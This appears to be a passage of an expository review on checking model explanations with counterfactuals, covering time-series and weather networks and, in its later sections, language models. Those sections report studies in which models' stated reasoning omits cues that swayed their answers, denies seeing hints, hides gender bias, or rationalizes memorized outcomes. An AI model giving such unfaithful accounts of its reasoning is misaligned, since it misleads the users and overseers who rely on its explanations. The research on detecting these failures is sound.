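Their synthetic data let readers check whether a counterfactual changes the right inputs. In the first dataset, only six of the twelve inputs affect the label. CounTS changed those six 1.33 times as much as the other six, against 1.25 times for the next best method. In the second, a spike in an active channel can switch the output on, and the task is to delay the switch by 20 steps. When only one of the three channels was active, CounTS changed it 0.73 times as much as the other two combined, against 0.71 times for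 the next best method.

These gains are modest, since spreading the changes evenly would score 1.0 in the first test and 0.5 in the second. CounTS did better than that, but roughly 40% of its changes in the first test and more than half in the second were still to irrelevant inputs. Holding the background variables fixed also leaves fewer ways to reach the desired label. In the first test, CounTS reached it in 70% of cases, compared with 78% for a search like Wachter and colleagues'. On real sleep recordings the two were about equal, at 89% and 90%.

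### Finding the moment that settled a forecast

Some forecasting models output a probability distribution over possible futures. Raman, Hung and Loog (2022), in *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?*, use the width of this distribution to find the part of the past that made the future predictable. They choose a future period, slide a short window along the past, and compute the model's forecast for that period from each position of the window. They then measure the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy. For a single value with a normal distribution, the entropy is

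½ log(2πeσ²)

where σ is the standard deviation. Halving σ lowers the entropy by 0.69, whatever its starting value. The saliency of a past moment is the square of the rate at which the entropy changes as the window passes it. Because formulas for the entropy exist for many common distributions, the method needs no extra training, and it doesn't need to know what actually happened afterward.

Raman and colleagues demonstrate the saliency method on a simulated group conversation. Until a listener nods, the next turn could go to the person on either side of the speaker, but after the nod only one outcome remains. The saliency peaked at the frame where the nod began, 45 frames before the period they wanted to explain. However, they calculated the distribution from the futures that the simulation allowed, as a perfect model would, instead of training a forecasting network.

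They note that, for a real network, the method finds what the model treats as salient given its data, which may not be true of human behavior. They warn that mistaking one for the other could lead to prejudice or misdiagnosis. They call the highlighted moments "candidate causes", which an expert should investigate.

The method also misses errors like the one in January, because adding 6 GW to every possible outcome doesn't change the entropy. A faulty temperature reading that raised the whole forecast without making it more or less certain would therefore receive no saliency, however large the error.

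### Checking against known causes

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a past week had gone differently. Researchers can measure whether a counterfactual is valid, sparse or similar to recorded data, but they need a simulation or an experiment to check whether the changed history would have led to the changed future. Höllig (2025), in *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, developed a measure of whether counterfactuals are consistent with causal relations, and benchmark datasets for it. The results suggest that generating causally coherent counterfactuals needs more research.

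Researchers have recently made this comparison directly in tests of time-series foundation models, which are networks trained on large collections of series that can forecast a new one from its history without further training. Some also accept planned future values of an outside input, so a user can run the model with two different plans and treat the difference between the forecasts as the effect of changing the plan. This is a what-if query, but a search for the smallest change depends on the same model responses whenever it alters those inputs.

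In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, Won (2026) simulated mechanical systems and ran each one from the same state with different inputs to measure the exact effect of the input. With their standard settings, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS barely responded to changes in the input. These two models mostly relate the output to the input at the same moment, whereas the systems respond with a delay. Chronos-2 got the direction right but predicted only 33% to 80% of the true effect. On a simple oscillator, its error was 0.67, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. A classical linear model fitted to the same history had an error of 0.01.

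This failure could badly distort a counterfactual. If a model predicts a third of an input's true effect, a search will return roughly three times the necessary change, and the result will still be valid. If the model ignores the input, the search will find nothing, even though the input matters. Won improved Chronos-2 considerably with 26 minutes of extra training on simulated systems, which cut its error on the oscillator to 0.17. But the extra training made it somewhat worse at ordinary forecasting, and classical methods remained clearly better on three of four real machines.

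A model can also show too large an effect because it learns from associations. Suppose that raising the electricity price by £10 lowers demand by 0.2 GW, and that each one-degree drop in temperature raises demand by 0.4 GW. If prices are typically £10 higher when it is a degree colder, recorded demand will be 0.2 GW higher when the price is £10 higher. If a planner enters a higher price, the model may then forecast higher demand because it treats the price as a sign of cold weather.

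Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested whether four foundation models confuse association with the effect of an intervention. In the simulated data, a third variable affected both the input and the output, and the true effect of the input was always 1. Bai compared each model's estimates with those it gave when the input varied at random, which removes the third variable's influence on the input. When the third variable was hidden, this influence inflated the estimated effect by 0.57 to 0.95 on average.

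Giving a model the future values of the third variable removes the inflation in ordinary regression, but Chronos-2 kept 58% of it and TiRex-2 kept all of it. A probe could detect from the models' internal values, with 94% to 96% accuracy, whether the input had varied at random, so the models had relevant information that their forecasts didn't use. Bai's best recipe for further training, which used 3,000 simulated series, reduced the inflation by 52% to 61% and increased the ordinary forecasting error by only 1% to 3%.

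*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) changed the process that generates a series and compared the forecasts of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 with the series that the changed process produced. Both models may overestimate how long the effects of past values persist. In a model with this bias, one faulty reading could influence forecasts for too long, and a counterfactual that corrected the reading would then exaggerate the error's effect on later days.

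## What-if tests of deep-learning weather models

The researchers who tested time-series foundation models knew how each series should respond to a different input because they had written the equations that generated it. Almost the same check is possible with real weather data, because physicists know the laws that govern moving air and weather services run programs that solve approximate versions of them. Researchers can therefore use theory and simulation to work out what a hurricane would have done in dry air, without relying on the neural network.

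### How the models step forward

A deep weather model takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere and predicts the snapshot some hours later. It feeds each prediction back in as the next input until it reaches the desired day. In 2023, Pangu-Weather slightly outperformed the leading physics-based model on standard measures. Each of its snapshots contains the temperature, humidity, wind and height at 13 pressure levels, plus four quantities at the surface. With a grid point every quarter of a degree, that comes to about 70 million numbers.

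The training data come mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model. Training adjusts the network until the next snapshot it predicts is close to the one in ERA5. Nothing guarantees that its forecasts obey the laws of physics, so a good forecast could come from general patterns the network learned about how air moves or from resemblance to particular past cases.

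### Disturbing an average atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) intervened on Pangu's starting state. They began with a seasonal average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and added a disturbance in one place. To keep the average itself from changing, they computed each step as

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

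where N is the network and x̄ is the average atmosphere. The bracket is the change that Pangu would make to the average in one step. Subtracting it holds the average still, so anything that moves does so because of the disturbance. The term f is a steady push, which they used in only one experiment, to heat the tropics by 0.1 °C a day.

The effects of each disturbance spread outward at realistic speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in training prevents that. The tropical heating produced a train of waves that reached the middle latitudes over 5 to 20 days, as theory predicts. In another experiment, they lowered the pressure in the middle of the atmosphere and left the air at rest. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 meters per second. After three hours it had sped up to 10 meters per second and begun to turn clockwise,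 and after six it was blowing almost parallel to the pressure contours, as the Earth's rotation requires.

Hakim and Masanam also placed weak low-pressure systems in the subtropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep didn't intensify, while deeper ones grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a system that had grown rapidly with moisture died out. This is the right direction of change, but Pangu doesn't explicitly calculate the heat that condensing water releases, which drives real hurricanes, so a learned association between moist air and growing storms could have the same effect. Hakim and Masanam compared their results with published research, not with the same experiments run in a physics-based model, and describe the agreement as qualitative.

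### Tiny errors that fail to grow

Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu does not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny differences that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements. They started five forecasts from slightly different states and measured how far the winds diverged. When the initial differences were as large as the usual uncertainty about the current weather, Pangu and ICON, a physics-based model, gave similar results. Selz and Craig then made the initial differences 1,000 times smaller. In ICON, these differences grew extremely fast in areas of storms and heavy rain, then spread to larger scales. In Pangu, the variance of the winds across the forecasts only tripled in three days and ended up five orders of magnitude below ICON's.

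The error matters for questions about how far ahead weather can be predicted. In Pangu, the variance grows at a rate of about 2.2 per day whatever its size. Making the initial error 1,000 times smaller divides the variance by a million, which would extend the forecast by ln(1,000,000)/2.2, or about six days. Each further reduction of the same size would add another six days, without limit. In the real atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement adds less. This flaw has little effect on today's forecasts, because their initial errors are still large enough for the slower kind of growth to dominate.

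In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six models, including the newer GraphCast and GenCast, and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. GraphCast came closest to ICON's early growth, but its differences were noise scattered across the map rather than concentrated where it was raining. Two other models lost their fast growth completely when they ran on CPUs instead of GPUs. Someone who measured only the size of the response might have concluded that these models had learned the physics.

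Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. Pangu consists of four separately trained networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When the researchers ran each one continuously, the 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, tiny errors grew rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. That growth wasn't clearly physical, since it didn't reliably start where it was raining and eventually produced too much small-scale variation.

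Clearer evidence came from a simpler system with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, recorded at widely spaced times, made good forecasts but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Networks with the same architecture trained on every variable at every time step showed something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. This suggests that a network can learn the average influence of small-scale processes without reproducing the errors that grow from them.

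Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. On ERA5, one such network was skillful up to 6.5 days into the past, and its forecasting counterpart up to 9.1 days ahead. Physical equations fail quickly when run backward, because processes such as friction then amplify small errors instead of damping them. Later weather doesn't cause earlier weather, so predictive skill alone can't show that a network has learned what causes what.

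### Tracing a storm back to its starting conditions

Gradients are useful here because they measure a forecast's sensitivity to every input at once, and testing every possible disturbance to the starting state would take far too long. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to study Xynthia, a cyclone that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. The model it examines, SFNO, is a successor to the early weather network FourCastNet and forecasts in six-hour steps.

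They ran it for six steps, to forecast the storm 36 hours ahead, and calculated the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay:

K = ½ Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) / N

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the eastward and northward winds at grid point i, and N is the number of points. They then worked backward through all six steps to find how K depends on each number in the starting state. They could compare their results with a 2014 study of the same storm that used the adjoint of a physics-based model, a linearized version that traces sensitivities backward.

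The two sets of maps had very similar shapes. Both showed that the winds depended most on a narrow filament of moist air west of the Azores, and both contained the same S-shaped pattern in the northward wind. The network's maps were coarser, with lower peaks, and had two suspicious features. They showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere for which Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason, and a heavy dependence on the height of the pressure levels, which partly masked the influence of the other variables.

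A gradient describes the effects of only infinitesimal changes, so the researchers also altered the starting state by amounts comparable to ordinary measurement error and reran the forecast. Adding the changes suggested by the gradient raised the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in places, and subtracting them lowered it by about as much, in a storm whose kinetic energy exceeded 200 m²/s². Similar changes 20 degrees farther west had almost no effect. Sea-level pressure responded less than in the physics-based model, which may mean that the network imperfectly captures the relationships between its variables.

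Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, so the match doesn't show that the network would do as well on a new storm. Baño-Medina and colleagues reply that the storm made up only 0.01% of the training samples and was unlikely to have shaped the network much. The match is consistent with the missing butterfly effect, because a sensitivity map can have the right broad shape even if the model lacks the small-scale processes that make tiny errors grow rapidly.

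Researchers can also use gradients to search for counterfactuals, much as Wachter and colleagues did. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the starting state that would make Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, turn west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They found a version of Fiona with a Sandy-like track and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms for emergency planning, which is sensible only if the model represents them well.

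### Removing the strongest storms from training

None of these tests shows whether a network can forecast an event stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing storms from the training data and retraining FourCastNet from scratch. Leave-one-out attribution also removes data and retrains, but with one example at a time.

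The researchers removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes. This removed a quarter of the data. To check whether having less data affected the results, they made another version by removing the same number of snapshots at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. They made two more versions by removing the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. They trained 25 networks, five on each of these four versions and five on the full data, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

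| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Strengthen fairly realistically, though not quite enough |
| Random snapshots without strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong tropical cyclones everywhere | Barely fall below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Many Pacific storms fall well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms fall well below 970 hPa |

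The networks trained without strong cyclones stopped strengthening a storm soon after it passed 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. If the forecast began when the storm was already stronger than that, they weakened it toward values seen in training, even though the rare starting state was accurate. Nothing in the output warned of the error. These networks forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

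These networks' training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, so an engineer who compared the cyclone's pressure with the global range in the data would have found nothing unusual. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts instead of condensing moisture, and their winds are arranged differently.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help the networks forecast Pacific storms. The networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones matched the full version on 3 of the 13 Pacific storms and did worse on the rest, perhaps because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. They evidently learned something about strong cyclones that applies in both oceans, even though the inputs implicitly reveal location and could have let them learn separate rules for each.

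Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone should satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the center, V the wind speed, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obeyed this balance. The forecast storms broke it within about 200 km of the center, and networks trained on all the data did no better than those trained without strong cyclones. A missing physical law therefore doesn't explain why only the latter failed to forecast strong storms.

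### General patterns with a limited range

The evidence suggests that these networks do more than memorize past weather but don't fully capture its physics. Meteorologists once estimated that forecasting by finding a close match in past weather would require about 10³⁰ years of records, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues note, and these networks learned from about 40. Pangu also produced realistic responses to disturbances in an atmosphere that had never existed. But its training data included real hurricanes of every strength, so its realistic hurricanes don't contradict FourCastNet's failure. A network can combine familiar processes in new ways or places and still be unable to simulate them at strengths beyond those in its training data.

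A flood in Dubai in April 2024 tested this outside the tropics. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rainfall reached 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. GraphCast and another model, AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Storms of the same kind had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, so the models could have learned from those.

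To test this, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 mm of rain. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure. The forecast clearly depended on distant storms. But the altered data also trained GraphCast to predict at most 30 mm in such weather, which could have lowered the forecast even if the original network could extrapolate from weaker storms. The FourCastNet experiment is better evidence on extrapolation because it left out examples without adding false ones.

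### Record-breaking weather and newer models

Deep-learning weather models often transfer only part of what they learn from other places. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a grid point broke the record for that place and month since 1979. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind records. GraphCast, Pangu and FuXi were generally more accurate than the leading physics-based model, HRES, over all weather, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time. The networks underestimated how hot, cold or windy the records would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

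Many of these records would have been ordinary temperatures in another place or month, so the networks had probably learned from similar values elsewhere. They may have done worse than HRES partly because they were all designed to predict an average outcome, which smooths out extremes. Selecting cases for their extreme outcomes also makes cautious forecasts look bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

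Newer models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average, and they predict the paths of tropical cyclones very well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with a physics-based system on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, the FGN model gave a higher probability to the storm's true position. But FGN and the version of GenCast tested on the 2025 storms tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

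The difference between path and strength forecasts makes sense if the networks rely on familiar patterns. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are usually ordinary even around an unusual cyclone. When the path is rare, the networks can lose their advantage. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

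Some of the weakness in predicted wind speed comes from the data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a global database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were about as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. Deep weather models can therefore avoid making storms too weak. But this result doesn't show that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its database, and testing that would take another withholding experiment. Sun and colleagues considered retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch too expensive even for the Dubai study, so their direct evidence on unseen cyclones still comes from FourCastNet.

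The physical flaws have lasted longer. All six models that Selz and Craig tested in 2026 still lacked the butterfly effect. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that storms simulated by two AI models still departed from the balance between wind and pressure near their centers, even when the storms looked convincing.

A warmer climate would pose several of these difficulties at once. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which deep models' short-term forecasts stayed fairly robust under climate change. This fits the evidence that the models learn patterns they can apply in new conditions. But warming also makes heat records more frequent, and Zhang and colleagues found that the networks' errors grew with each degree above the previous record.

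## Language models that explain their own predictions

A deep weather model outputs only numbers, so people have to work out why it forecast a hurricane. A language model, a network trained to continue text, can output a prediction and an explanation of it in the same reply. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what determined the prediction.

Counterfactuals can test a language model's explanations of its own predictions. Suppose an engineer gives a model the January readings, and it forecasts 35.8 GW "because today's demand is already high". The engineer can change today's demand to test the stated cause, then change the temperature to test an unstated one. If the explanation is complete, the forecast should hardly move when 40 °C becomes 4 °C. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the engineer would have to ask each version of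 the question many times.

### Influences that explanations leave out

The early tests planted cues in questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text that pushed language models toward a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text shifted the answers significantly, but the models' reasoning didn't mention it. Researchers later found that newer reasoning models sometimes wrote that they saw no hints in a question, even though hints had influenced their answers.

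Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

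A planted cue tests only the influence that a researcher already suspects. Matton and colleagues instead test every concept in a question:

1. A second language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with each one removed or changed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times.
3. A concept's causal effect is Σ p′ log(p′/p), where p and p′ are the probabilities of each answer before and after the change. In the nursing example, gender has an effect of about 0.42.
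4. The second model counts how often the explanations cite each concept.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These samples are too small to rank the models reliably. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's 0.75 runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

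The particular omissions are more informative than the scores. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which man was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, explaining that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered the model's safety training, and its explanations omitted this. GPT-3.5 scored higher, but its explanations more often hid a social bias, which is arguably worse.

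*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden influences in ordinary use. Their program samples a model's replies to real user prompts, flags surprising behavior, and runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt. In one case, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced this to 4 of 30.

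### Predicting the model's answer to another question

An explanation that reflects how a model produces its answers should help a reader predict its other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

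Chen and colleagues had language models write altered questions for each explanation. Human readers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers compared it with the model's actual answer. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the answers readers inferred matched GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more faithful.

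A reader might have guessed many of those answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.33. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's record. The altered cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers, and explanations removed between 11% and 37% of their errors.

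However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the possible error, which the researchers interpret as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it came from information that another model could supply. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's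 answers, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A language model can also write a counterfactual for its own prediction. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), the model makes as few edits as possible to a film review to reverse its sentiment. The counterfactual is valid if the model, run again on the edited review, predicts the opposite sentiment. Unlike a search program, which tries many inputs, the model has to predict how it will classify the edited review.

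Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could run the models on every combination and find the nearest valid counterfactual exactly. They asked the models for counterfactuals with and without an instruction to make the smallest change. The results for OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, are typical. Overshoot is the extra distance beyond the nearest valid counterfactual, as a share of the largest distance in the data.

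| Task | Overshoot, no instruction | Overshoot, smallest change | Exactly nearest, no instruction | Exactly nearest, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| House prices | 42% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 0% | 18% |

Without the instruction, all of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but many were extreme. When it had to raise a predicted house price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. With the instruction, only around 40% of its counterfactuals were valid. Overshoot was low in that setting, but it was measured only for the valid counterfactuals, whose original inputs were probably already close to the boundary. Across all seven models, the instruction lowered average validity on the income task from 97% to 36%.

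In the January example, an answer of the first kind would be "had it been 15 °C, the alarm would have stayed off", which is true but gives little information about where the threshold lies. An answer of the second kind would be "had it been 39 °C, the alarm would have stayed off", which is false.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues investigated why the counterfactuals failed. In 30 reasoning transcripts, a DeepSeek model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if some other model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable predictions didn't explain the failures, because 91% of one model's failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Poor arithmetic didn't explain them either, since o3 compared distances perfectly.

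Validity also tends to rise with model size. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise in validity of about 12 percentage points. On the reviews, with the simplest prompt, validity ranged from 3% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 94% for a 72-billion-parameter model.

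Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the decisive words before editing them. The edits then overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. They conclude that listing the words first made the counterfactuals less faithful, but their results are mixed. Average validity was 63%, compared with 62% for the simplest prompt, although it fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. Either way, agreement with human judgment doesn't show that a counterfactual is valid.

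### Training models to predict their own behavior

After a model had replied to a prompt, Karvonen and colleagues asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behavior, and trained it on the answers from their experiments. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions, and a much larger Qwen model on about 40,000.

They then tested both models on a kind of question not used in this training. A user gives an opinion about who is to blame in a dispute, and the model is asked whether its verdict would have changed without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

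On new cases from the program, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversation but had no special knowledge of the model. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on each other's behavior, and each learned to predict the other as well as that model predicted itself. So the training seems to have taught them facts about a model's behavior that any capable observer could learn, rather than giving them better access to their own workings.

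Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behavior. They misled strong readers because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Good results with planted cues may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted cues but by only 2 points on more general questions.

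### Consistency checks on forecasts

People also use language models to forecast events such as elections. Even when the outcome is years away, researchers can check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) introduced several such checks for forecasts, including rewording a question and changing its date. For example, the predicted number of people who will have climbed Everest should never fall as the date moves later.

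| Change | Questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negate | Will demand exceed 33 GW tomorrow? Will it be 33 GW or less? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Reword | Will demand exceed 33 GW tomorrow? Will tomorrow's demand be above 33 GW? | The probabilities are equal |
| Move the deadline | Will demand exceed 33 GW by Friday? By Sunday? | Sunday's probability is at least as high |
| Add a condition | Will it freeze? If it freezes, will demand exceed 33 GW? Will both happen? | The first two probabilities multiply to give the third |

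Suppose a model gives 50% and 60% for the two questions in the first row. If it bought bets at those prices, it would pay £1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which would pay £1, and would lose 10p whatever happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee in this way. Their imaginary market adjusts its prices as people trade, and for probabilities p and q of an event and its opposite, the profit is

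−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This gives a score of 0.010 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, which they treat as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but their score is 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built on eight language models. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, and the correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, such as the one on conditional probabilities. The correlation for that check may be so high partly because the check is hard to pass without reasoning about the events. A model that gives 50% for every question passes the first three checks in the table but fails the last, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

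Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts until they agreed with its answers to related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but not on others, and didn't make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) instead trains a small language model to revise the forecasts for a group of related events together, using the reasons given for each one.

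Consistency checks are especially useful for distant events. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked for probabilities of stock returns on single days 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. Average inconsistency was about the same at all three distances (0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077).

Passing these checks doesn't show that a forecast has a sound basis. A model that treated the January reading of 40 °C as valid could give consistent answers about an alarm that should be off.

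### Reasons or remembered outcomes

The reasons human forecasters give help a little in judging whether a forecast is sound. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score more than 55,000 written explanations from a forecasting tournament for 60 features, such as the use of statistics. The combined score had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, but 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. People's ratings of the explanations depended heavily on length, which had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

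A language model may also have read about the outcome during training. Researchers who test it on past events sometimes tell it to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares this pretended ignorance with real ignorance, using events from before and after the models' training data ended. The models' reasoning could look much the same in both cases, but they were more confident and accurate about events they might remember. When a model had memorized the outcome, its reasoning justified an answer it already had. The gap in accuracy was a more reliable sign of this than the reasoning itself.

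Consistency checks can't detect memorized outcomes, because the true outcomes are always consistent with one another. Moving a question's deadline can still help if one compares the change in the forecast with the model's stated reasons. One question in that study was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, and Finland joined on April 4. Suppose a model gives Finland's application as the reason for a high probability, and an engineer moves the deadline to the end of March and then to the end of April. If the probability rises from 5% to 97%, the application can't explain the change, because Finland had applied in May 2022, before both deadlines. A ceremony scheduled between the two deadlines could explain it, but then the model's stated reasons should include the ceremony.

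Changing the names is another way to test for memory. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for an alternative history where Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 replies, but when the researchers replaced his name with an invented one, it described a peace-seeking leader in only 3 of 30. Inventing a country for the NATO question would prevent the model from recalling the outcome. It would also remove legitimate knowledge about the country, so a change in the forecast would be evidence of memory only if the question included all the facts that the stated reasons relied on.
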